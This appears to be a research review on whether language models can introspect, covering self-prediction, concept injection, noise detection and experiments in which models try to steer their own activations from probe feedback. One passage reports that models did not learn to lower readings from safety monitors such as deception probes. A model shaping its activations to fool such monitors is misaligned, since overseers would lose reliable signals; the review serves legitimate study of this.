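Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds privileged access. You know whether you are hungry without checking, while other people have to go by your expression or what you tell them. A language model has privileged access if it uses something about its own activations that an observer could not recover from the text alone. Researchers disagree about how strict this standard should be, and the dispute began over a much simpler internal state than an activation.

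### Reports of sampling temperature

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's text is. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first has a 98% chance at T = 0.5 and a 79% chance at T = 1.5.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the model's sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

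Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer. The definition excludes Gemini's report that it had read a poem aloud several times while composing it, which Comșa and Shanahan attribute to imitation of human writers. They did not measure how often the temperature reports were right.

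Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this definition too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he learned of it from an instrument anyone could have read. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be a process that gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

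They first repeated the experiment with four newer models, asking for factual, crazy or ordinary sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, models judged the temperature used to generate other models' sentences. Self-reports were no more accurate than these judgements, and neither did better than guessing.

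The first result is convincing evidence that the models were judging style. The second is weaker than it looks, because a task that everyone fails can't reveal an advantage. Temperature is also an awkward state to test because the division by T happens after the last layer, so the activations contain no trace of it until a sampled token comes back as input. A model could in principle use the probability it had assigned to that token, which an outsider could only estimate, but there is no particular reason training would have led it to learn this.

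### Beating an outside observer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already compared models with outsiders on a task that models can learn. They asked each model about its own hypothetical behaviour, such as which character would come second in its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u".

Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number about Llama's. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted it only 31.8% of the time. When both models were trained to predict GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did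 not close the gap.

GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour also shifted when that behaviour changed. The team trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out what they would answer and then extracting the second character of that answer. This would explain why they could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since they can't compose a whole story in one pass through the layers. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", which is of more practical interest. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right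 about Llama 76.5% of the time.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a general problem with such comparisons. A model may predict its own behavior better than another model does simply because the two were trained on different data, so its advantage isn't necessarily due to introspection. Training each model to predict the other shows that the gap doesn't come from one being more capable, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. Comparing the model with a near-copy of itself would be a stricter test.

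The condition on computation in Song and colleagues' definition also causes a problem here. Anyone who can query Llama can give it the original prompt and look at the second character of its response, which takes no more computation than asking Llama to predict that character. Taken literally, the definition would exclude self-prediction, yet Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access. Whether self-prediction counts depends on what the third party is allowed to do, which the definition leaves partly open.

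More recently, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reported that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (how they respond to inputs) and that they acquire it in ordinary training. Both studies concern behaviour. A model could predict its answer by computing it, even if it could not report its activity along a direction a researcher has chosen.

### Representations of representations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. In second-order computation, the model forms a representation about one of its own representations, such as "I got this answer by guessing". They consider privileged access insufficient because a model may predict its own behavior better than any outsider by simulating itself, which involves only its ordinary computation.

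They give the example of a model that classifies a review as positive. It uses its activations to do so, since all its computations go through them, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects on its sentiment representations. They compare introspection to "reflection" in some programming languages, which lets a program obtain a description of its own variables as well as use their values.

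Accurate reports can't establish that a model represents an internal state as its own. Suppose a simple rule in the model produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually long. The reports might be reliable and would depend on the right internal state, but the model wouldn't represent that state as its own. Singh and colleagues therefore want experiments in which a model using such a rule would give different reports from one that represents the state as its own, and eventually evidence about the mechanism.

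Some philosophers think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on others. Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection belongs to that tradition and is much easier to meet, so part of the dispute is about which concept of introspection to use. For safety purposes, comparing the model with an outsider seems more useful than applying the second-order condition. A crude rule that reliably reported tampering would be valuable, while a report that anyone could have worked out from the text would add nothing.

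### Guessing the labels from the text

Ji-An and colleagues argued that a model must monitor its activations to predict labels computed from them, but it doesn't need to if the text predicts the labels equally well. Singh and colleagues tested whether the text does, using Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and the same dataset of moral and immoral conduct.

For labels based on principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the average of each sentence's token vectors, before any layer had processed them. This is close to counting words, because it ignores word order and context. The classifier matched or beat the model when it was trained on as many examples as the model had in its prompt. They present the first component in detail and report similar results for the others.

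For the morality axis, the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels were shuffled before the probe was trained. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but each sentence still has a definite value along it, so a model with access to its activations could in principle learn to report that value. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

The word-count classifier is better evidence than the collapse on arbitrary directions, because it shows directly that a system without access to the models' activations could get the same scores. We would expect the collapse if the models relied on meaning, but, as with the late components, they may have had too few examples to identify the direction. So the objection does apply to the reporting task, and neither the original successes nor these failures show whether the models have access to their own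 activations.

### Changing the state behind a report

A more direct test is to change the model's internal state without changing the text, then check whether the model's report changes to match. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* applied this test to competing answers to a question. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about the capital.

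To measure how strongly each answer was present, the researchers copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the activations at "x". They counted how often the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York, and sorted the counts into low, medium and high. They then gave the model 30 questions with these labels and had it predict the labels for hundreds of others.

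On factual questions, the models were right 42–54% of the time, depending on the model and the answer in question, compared with 33% for guessing. On a second task, about which noun a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39–43% and Llama scored barely above chance.

Next, the researchers added an activation that encoded the false answer while the model processed the question. Gemma's share of "high" reports for the false answer rose from 17% to 47% on the factual questions, and Llama's rose from 7% to 24%. On the pronoun task, adding the activation did not change Llama's reports.

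Singh and colleagues showed that the models' accuracy in this study doesn't require self-access either. They gave a classifier only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It was right 48–57% of the time and matched or beat the models in each comparison. They suspect it picked up simple properties such as how common a name is, which affects both how well a model remembers a fact and how easily a prompt can override it.

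The effect of the added activation is harder to attribute to the text, since the words stayed the same. But adding a vector for New York may affect the model much as another mention of New York would. The model could then predict the label the way it does for ordinary questions, as if the text contained that extra mention.

A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report single values from their own computation, such as the activation of one MLP neuron at one token. On ordinary text, the reports of Llama 3.2 1B correlated closely with the true values. They then overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran. For neurons in the late layers, at any token but the last, the reports were unrelated to the new value. The model had learned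 to estimate the neuron's activity from other information that usually correlates with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

Including overwritten values in the training largely fixed the problem. It also made the reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The benefit carried over to new token positions but not to neurons or layers outside the training.

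Overwriting one neuron is a cleaner intervention than adding a vector for New York, because the researchers know exactly what the correct report is. Tang and colleagues want models to report both natural and altered values correctly, since a model that succeeds only on altered values may only be detecting that something is abnormal. Their models had special training, so the results don't show how much access an ordinary model has to its activations.

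### A fixed sentence with a hidden score

The outsider objection is even more obvious for control. As Aoki and colleagues point out, a model that has seen kind acts with the label 1 can write about another kind act, and the words will raise its reading on the morality axis.

They extend the objection to the implicit control task, in which the researchers supply the sentence. The model may still plan a sentence about kindness that it never writes, and traces of that plan may appear in its activations on the supplied text. The tokens are the same either way, so this would be a real change in the activations. But the model would have learned what to plan from the examples rather than from its activations.

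Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. They told the model to maximise a score but to reply with the same given sentence every time. After each reply, they gave the model a number from 0 to 100 that a probe had computed from the model's activations on that sentence. Nothing in the prompt revealed what the number measured. Each session lasted 50 turns, and the team used about 250 sentences for each of three probes, which measured sentiment, morality and truth.

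Each sentence went through three kinds of session. In the first, the score rose with the probe's output, so a more positive sentiment reading scored higher. In the second, the score was reversed, and in the third it was random. In the middle layer, sentiment readings became more positive over the 50 turns in all three kinds of session, so only the difference between the normal and reversed sessions can count as evidence of control.

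The team tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models on three datasets at five depths. They measured success in two ways, by the probe's output and by the model's own answer when asked, for instance, whether the sentence was positive or negative. Of the resulting 120 tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction after a correction for the number of tests. All the effects were small, with Cohen's d below 0.5 for the probe's output and a similar limit for the answers. Significant results were more common in the sentiment tests (24 of 40) than in the truth tests (8 of 40), and more common for Qwen3-8B (19 of 30) than for Qwen3-32B (6 of 30).

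Chance alone would not produce 45 such results, so this is not a clean null result. Aoki and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, that the models "do not demonstrate control". They changed this to "reliable control" in the September 2026 version, which fits the data better.

Some of the significant differences may not be due to control. Sentiment readings rose in every kind of session, so the model probably received higher numbers under the normal score than under the reversed one. If a high score makes the activations slightly more positive, as good news might, the readings in the two kinds of session would diverge even without any attempt to control them. This feedback loop is most plausible for sentiment, which accounted for more than half of the significant results.

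### Outside writers

Baldelli and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's score could move in the requested direction. They designed each experiment to rule out at least one of these ways.

| How the score could move | Model writes its own sentences | Another model writes them | Sentence is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer learns from the scores which sentences do well | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
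| The model chooses sentences by consulting its own activations | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The model processes a given sentence differently | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The 42 scores included the concept probes and the random mixtures of principal components. Twelve others were based on the part of the activations that a separate model's encoding of the sentence could not predict. Another twelve measured the path the activations take through a sentence, such as how sharply they turn from one token to the next.

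In the first experiment, five models each wrote sentences for themselves and for the other four to process. The model that processed the sentences was called the subject, and the writer saw scores that came from the subject's activations. Readings also drift as a conversation gets longer, so for every session the team ran a matching one with random scores and subtracted its readings.

Gemma 4 31B, which had moved its own scores by 24 points, moved the other models' scores by a similar amount. So did Qwen3.5-27B, which had moved its own by 11. To make the comparison fair, the researchers modelled the shift for each pair of different models as a sum:

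shift ≈ average + skill of the writer + sensitivity of the subject

Suppose the average shift is 5 points, and a model is 8 points better than average as a writer and 2 points more sensitive than average as a subject. When it writes for itself, it should produce a shift of 5 + 8 + 2 = 15 points. If it produced 20, access to its own activations might explain the other 5. In the experiment, no model did significantly better than predicted. The models could apparently learn from the scores alone which sentences to write, though the researchers had designed most of the scores to be hard to guess. The experiment could still have missed a small advantage, since the estimate is based on five models and assumes that skill and sensitivity add up.

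This comparison can't detect a model that processes sentences differently on purpose, because it could do so whoever wrote them. The second experiment therefore fixed the sentence for 30 turns and inserted it as the model's reply, so the model wrote nothing. Half of the sessions asked for a high score and half for a low one. The measure of control was

(real − random, when asked for high) − (real − random, when asked for low)

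where "real" and "random" are the model's readings in sessions with real and random scores. If the readings are 52 and 51 when the model should aim high, and 50.2 and 51 when it should aim low, the result is 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8 points. Subtracting the random-score sessions removes the effect of the instruction itself. Comparing the two instructions then removes any effect of real scores that has nothing to do with the goal.

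Three of the ten models showed an effect, measured as the gap between their readings when aiming high and when aiming low. Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 0.4 points, Qwen3.6-27B had one of 1.1, and Qwen3.5-27B had one of 1.8. The other seven models were all within 0.2 points of zero. Gemma's effect emerged only in the last turns, and at the end it was visible only when the prompt explained how the score worked. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, so it moved its readings by an average of about 0.9 points in each direction, which is less than a tenth of its shift when it could choose its own sentences.

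These signs of control are small, but they are the most convincing in any of the feedback experiments. The good-news loop is a less likely explanation here than in Aoki and colleagues' sentiment tests, because good news would have to raise 42 largely unrelated scores on average. The researchers can't rule out that random scores, which fluctuate more than real ones, affect the model differently under the two instructions. They don't know how the numbers in the prompt influence the activations on the sentence, and they make no claim about second-order representations.

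When the scores came from safety monitors, such as deception probes, no model learned to lower them, although one could raise them slightly.

### What a null result can show

Here too, a model could fail Aoki and colleagues' task because it hasn't learned how to do it, rather than because it lacks access to its activations. It gets only one number per turn and has to work out what that number measures. People in neurofeedback experiments can deliberately try one mental strategy after another. A model that has to give the same reply every time, with no room for written reasoning, may have no good way to try different strategies.

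The activations can change even when the sentence is fixed. In Aoki and colleagues' data, the readings drifted over the 50 turns while the sentence stayed the same. Even if the text did fully determine the activations, Aoki and colleagues argue, that would itself answer the question, because independent control would be impossible.

If an outsider that sees only the text does as well as the model, the task can be done without access to the model's activations, but the model may have used them anyway. For example, it could label a sentence's sentiment by reading its own representation of that sentiment, and give the same labels that the outsider gets from the words. Researchers can tell whether the model used its activations or the text only with tasks where the two lead to different answers.

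For seven of Baldelli and colleagues' models, the average effect with a fixed sentence was close to zero and measured precisely enough to make broad control over these scores very unlikely under those conditions. The models could still have controlled one or two directions, because that would barely change the average. For example, if a model moved one score by 8 points and left the other 41 unchanged, its average effect would be only 0.2.

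These results may not hold for more capable models. The largest model in the two fixed-sentence studies has 70 billion weights. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted its own behavior 13 to 17 percentage points more accurately than the other model did, but the advantage was less than one point for the older and weaker GPT-3.5.

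## Noticing planted concepts and holding concepts in mind

Tang and colleagues could check their models' reports because they had overwritten the values themselves. Concept injection allows the same kind of check on models that weren't trained for the task. The researcher adds a concept's direction to the activations, leaves the prompt unchanged, and asks the model whether it notices anything. An observer who sees only the prompt can't tell what the researcher added, so a correct answer is a promising sign of privileged access.

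### The injection procedure

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. To get a vector v for a concept such as bread, Lindsey took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. The main test used 50 randomly selected words.

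In a second prompt, the researcher tells the model that they can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The researcher steers at one layer by adding αv to the activations from just before this question until the end of the reply. The vector v keeps its original length here, so a strength of α = 2 adds twice the difference between bread and the average word.

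Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a hit if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, and named the right concept only after making that claim. The order matters because a steered model soon starts talking about the concept, and could then infer from its own words that something is wrong. In one trial with "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, used the word by accident in the same reply, and then changed its answer.

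### Detection rates and failures

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, had hits in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey ran 100 trials without an injection on each released model, and no model claimed to detect a thought.

At low strengths, the model usually denied noticing anything. Sometimes the concept appeared in the denial, as when an injection of "ocean" produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the model talked about the concept instead of answering the question. With "vegetables", it remarked that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, but at the same strength the model noticed some concepts and missed others. Abstract nouns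 such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect.

Two groups repeated the test on open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. They counted only coherent replies, so their rates are somewhat higher than Lindsey's method would give.

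| Model | Detects an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 4 | 39% | – | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | 40–42% | – | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B, by layer | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, by layer | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

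Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without it, Gemma claimed to detect a planted thought about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its 40% detection rate is not evidence that it could detect planted thoughts.

### A tendency to say yes

Injections do not seem to make a model more likely to say yes regardless of the question. When Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald also found little sign of a general bias.

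Researchers found a bias toward answering yes when the question resembled the original one, which asked the model whether it had received an injection itself. They injected a concept into Qwen3-235B and asked whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often as it did about itself, so its self-reports at those layers are almost no evidence that it noticed the injection.

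The bias was weaker at other layers. At layer 30, with a strength of 6, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed that a thought had been injected into it more often, in 54% of trials on average across strengths at this layer. A willingness to accept strange claims therefore probably explains some of that 54%, but not all of it. Lindsey's control questions for Claude had nothing to do with injection, so they could have missed this kind of bias.

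Macar and colleagues tested whether a single "yes" direction could explain the results in Gemma. They took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference A − B in one trial and B − A in another. If one injection raises the reading along the "yes" direction, the other lowers it by the same amount, so at most one of them should lead to a report. But for pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects, both injections led to a report 23% of the time. This rules out the simplest form of yes-bias, but a bias could depend on the activations in a more complicated way.

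### Odd text and spoken concepts

An injection could also make the prompt unexpected. A model pushed towards bread predicts text about bread and might infer from the mismatch that something is wrong. To test whether odd text alone is enough, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the "Ok" with which the model normally acknowledges the explanation before the question with the concept word, such as "Bread". With this change but no injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought.

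So a strange word in the text isn't enough to produce these reports. The control doesn't rule out that the model is reporting surprise caused by the injection. Such a report would still depend on a change in the activations, but by a cruder mechanism than "introspection" suggests.

A third explanation is that the model claims to detect a thought only because this lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore asked Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It could now mention bread without claiming to detect anything, but the detection rate was still 18%. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection and penalised naming any concept, and the models still detected some injections without false alarms. These controls support the claim to have detected something, but they don't show how the model arrives at the concept's name.

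### Detecting a disturbance without its content

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words regardless of the injected concept, whereas a model with partial access to that concept should make related mistakes, such as "flour" for bread.

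Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They may then name the right concept only because the steering eventually makes that word likely. The timing fits this explanation, since wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected the injection almost as often, but mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or late layers.

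Results for Claude suggest that it has more access to the content. Sonnet 4.5's default guess is "elephant", and Gurnee and colleagues found that word in the Jacobian lens while the model was still reading the question. When they added the lens direction for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message only, the model reported lightning, and did so only where its reply called for a concept. This worked for most concepts they tried. Writing about a similar experiment, Lederman and Mahowald caution that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them.

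In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injections to the model. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding a vector for a different word had less effect, as did adding the "bread" vector after the reply. The model therefore seems to compare its reply with the content of its earlier activations.

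### How an injection becomes a report

Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection reports to two kinds of MLP feature. "Gate" features promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection and weaken as the injection gets stronger. Features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", respond to pushes along particular directions and suppress the gates. Hundreds of thousands of carriers each have a small effect, so many different injections can switch off the default "No".

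When the researchers returned the top 200 gates to their normal levels during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into trials without an injection produced false reports in up to 25% of cases. The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no comparable effect, which is further evidence against a simple yes-bias.

The researchers also tested separately how well the model named concepts, by starting its reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Returning the gates to normal reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore rely on largely different parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald's results also suggest.

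To find out when the ability arises, Macar and colleagues tested public checkpoints of the language model Olmo 3.1 32B. The model first distinguished injections from ordinary trials after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect.

The models seem able to detect more planted concepts than they do by default. Ablating the direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A single trained vector, added at one layer throughout, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

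Gemma's circuit detects unusual activity and then turns off a denial. It resembles the simple rule Singh and colleagues imagined, which reports long activations without representing them as the model's own. The circuit is more elaborate than that rule, but nothing in the trace shows that it represents a thought as the model's own.

### Training models to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, argue that a model should be able to learn to detect injections easily. If activations vary normally from prompt to prompt, the best possible detector computes one dot product and compares it with a threshold. How well it can work depends on

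α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where the matrix Σ describes how activations usually vary. In the earlier example of two independent coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, a push of 3 units is about 0.3 standard deviations along the first coordinate but 3 along the second. The same push is therefore much easier to detect along a direction in which activations normally vary little.

Researchers fine-tuned seven models to detect and name injected concepts, using 500 concepts for training. The training included trials with no injection, with random noise, and with prompts that suggested the wrong concept. They tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the trained models gave false alarms in this test, but Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections.

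The models had learned to detect a particular family of directions. The researchers computed concept vectors in other ways and measured their cosine similarity to the original vectors, which is the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length 1. For methods with a similarity above 0.6, Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of the injections. It detected only 1% of those based on principal components, which had a similarity of 0.29. It detected no random directions, which is unsurprising because its training had taught it to answer "no" to random noise.

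Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered both trained and untrained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

The training also cut Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying only nine-tenths of the weight change preserved the model's detection ability but raised the maths score to just 33.2%.

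### Recognising noise and dropout

If the injected vector has no meaning, it gives the model no concept to name. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested two meaningless disturbances in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. Dropout sets a random share of the activation values to zero and scales up the rest. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each value.

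They showed two sentences to eight models of 8 to 36 billion weights, disturbed each model's processing of one sentence, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. The models might have picked the disturbed sentence whatever the question, so the team also asked other questions, such as which sentence was about animals. The models answered more than 95% of these correctly over a wide range of disturbance strengths. For most models, the team also ruled out one form of the odd-text explanation, that the model was just choosing the less probable sentence.

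When shown only one sentence, the models had to say whether there had been a disturbance. When there was no disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths that left simple comprehension intact, most models said yes for at least 66% of the sentences with dropout and at least 96% of those with noise. The same disturbances rarely led them to say yes to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French.

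Before any post-training, Olmo 3.1 32B did better than chance at identifying which of two sentences was disturbed, although it learned to detect concepts only after DPO. When given only one sentence, it rarely reported a disturbance even after post-training. A tendency to say no can't affect a choice between two sentences, so DPO may change how the model answers more than how sensitive it is.

Telling dropout from noise was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B got better at identifying both as the disturbances got stronger. With the labels "masking" for dropout and "jitter" for noise, Qwen3-32B identified up to 87% of the noise samples. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced this pattern. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a simple probe could easily separate the two disturbances, but that it is unclear how a model connects the difference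 to the right words.

Noise recognition is good evidence that models can report information about their activations that isn't in the text. But the noise is artificial, and a model could detect it without being able to identify what its activations would otherwise have represented.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Researchers can also ask a model to change its own activations. Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In every model, the activations were closer to that word's vector when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. In Opus 4.1, the effect disappeared by the final layer, so the word was present without affecting the output. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

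Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They used the Jacobian lens to read the model's J-space, the small part of its activations tied to words. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" at several layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. Words describing the task itself, such as "imagine" and "focused", also appeared.

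When the team asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". This is more impressive than the result with oranges because the model had to compute nine and seven, whereas it could have simply carried over words related to the citrus fruits in the instruction.

When the model was told to ignore a concept or a sum, the target appeared in the lens much less often than when the model was told to think about it. But the target still appeared more often than when the prompt didn't mention it, in which case it almost never appeared. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of a white bear think of one more often. "Don't think about" suppressed the target less than "ignore" did, and in some cases mentioning a concept had almost as much effect as asking the model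 to focus on it. So part of an instruction's effect probably comes from mentioning the concept.

### Activation control in 25 open models

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for the 25 open models that mostly could strengthen named concepts on command. The models did a similar copying task, with 50 sentences and 10 concrete concepts such as bread. The researchers computed each concept's direction much as Lindsey did and measured the average reading along it while the model copied the sentence. Their main measure, d′, resembles Cohen's d. It is the difference between the readings when the model is told to "think about" the concept and the readings with no instruction, in standard deviations of the no-instruction readings. They averaged d′ over the concepts and took the value at the best layer. It was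 above 5 for at least 20 of the models and reached 16 for GLM 4.6V, which has 106 billion weights. For GPT-OSS 20B it was only 0.8, which is weak evidence of any control because choosing the best layer favours positive values.

To measure how well the models could vary a concept's strength, the researchers asked for an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 and calculated the rank correlation between the requested intensity and the reading. The correlation is 1 if the readings are always in the right order. It was at least 0.7 for 19 or more of the models and rounded to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It measures only order, so the steps between readings could still be small or uneven.

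Models could also concentrate a concept in one part of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but none could restrict it to a chosen layer. Kowalski and colleagues tested this by naming a layer in the prompt and comparing the reading at that layer with readings at the same layer when the prompt named a different one. The largest effect was 0.05 standard deviations.

A transformer's structure makes it hard to hold a concept at only one layer. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so to hold the concept of bread only at layer 40, the model would have to cancel it immediately afterwards. Training has probably never rewarded this, and the model may not even represent which of its layers is layer 40.

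When the prompt told the models "do not think about" the concept, the readings in most of them were close to those without any instruction. Since this prompt also contains the word "bread", mentioning the concept can't fully explain the high readings with "think about". The result doesn't contradict the trace Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, because they looked for the concept at any layer and token, while Kowalski and colleagues averaged over tokens and used the layer where suppression worked best.

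A reader of the authors' online summary, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, questioned whether these results show control. To follow "don't think about bread", a model presumably has to represent that it should avoid bread. It may do so along a different direction, so a low reading along the ordinary bread direction doesn't show that the concept is absent. More generally, different instructions might just produce different representations of the task. The authors replied that representing the task and acting on it is close to what they wanted to measure.

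Control did not increase with size or general ability. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, had the best overall score, and several recent models were near the bottom. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a replication of Lindsey's experiment, found a difference between "think" and "don't think" instructions even in models with a billion weights or fewer. It suggests a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks a word as worth attending to. Lindsey proposes something similar, and suspects the mechanism developed for cases where the model has to talk about a topic.

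### Named concepts and unnamed directions

If attention works this way, that would explain why instructions succeed where feedback scores mostly fail. The word "bread" in a prompt already produces activity along the bread direction, and attention can copy that activity to later tokens, so the model doesn't have to find the direction or measure its own activity along it.

In the fixed-sentence experiment by Baldelli and colleagues, the model had no such word to start from and had to find a direction using only 30 scores. Explaining how the score was computed rarely helped, perhaps because most scores did not correspond to any word that attention could copy.

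Among the models that took both tests, Qwen3.5 9B raised named concepts by an average of 12.9 standard deviations at its best layer but showed no control from scores. Gemma 4 31B raised them by only 1.4, yet was one of the three models with a small effect from scores. The measures aren't directly comparable, but success at one task is a poor guide to success at the other. A model can follow an instruction to think about bread without using any information about its own activations, so even a very large effect on that task is not evidence that the model can access them.
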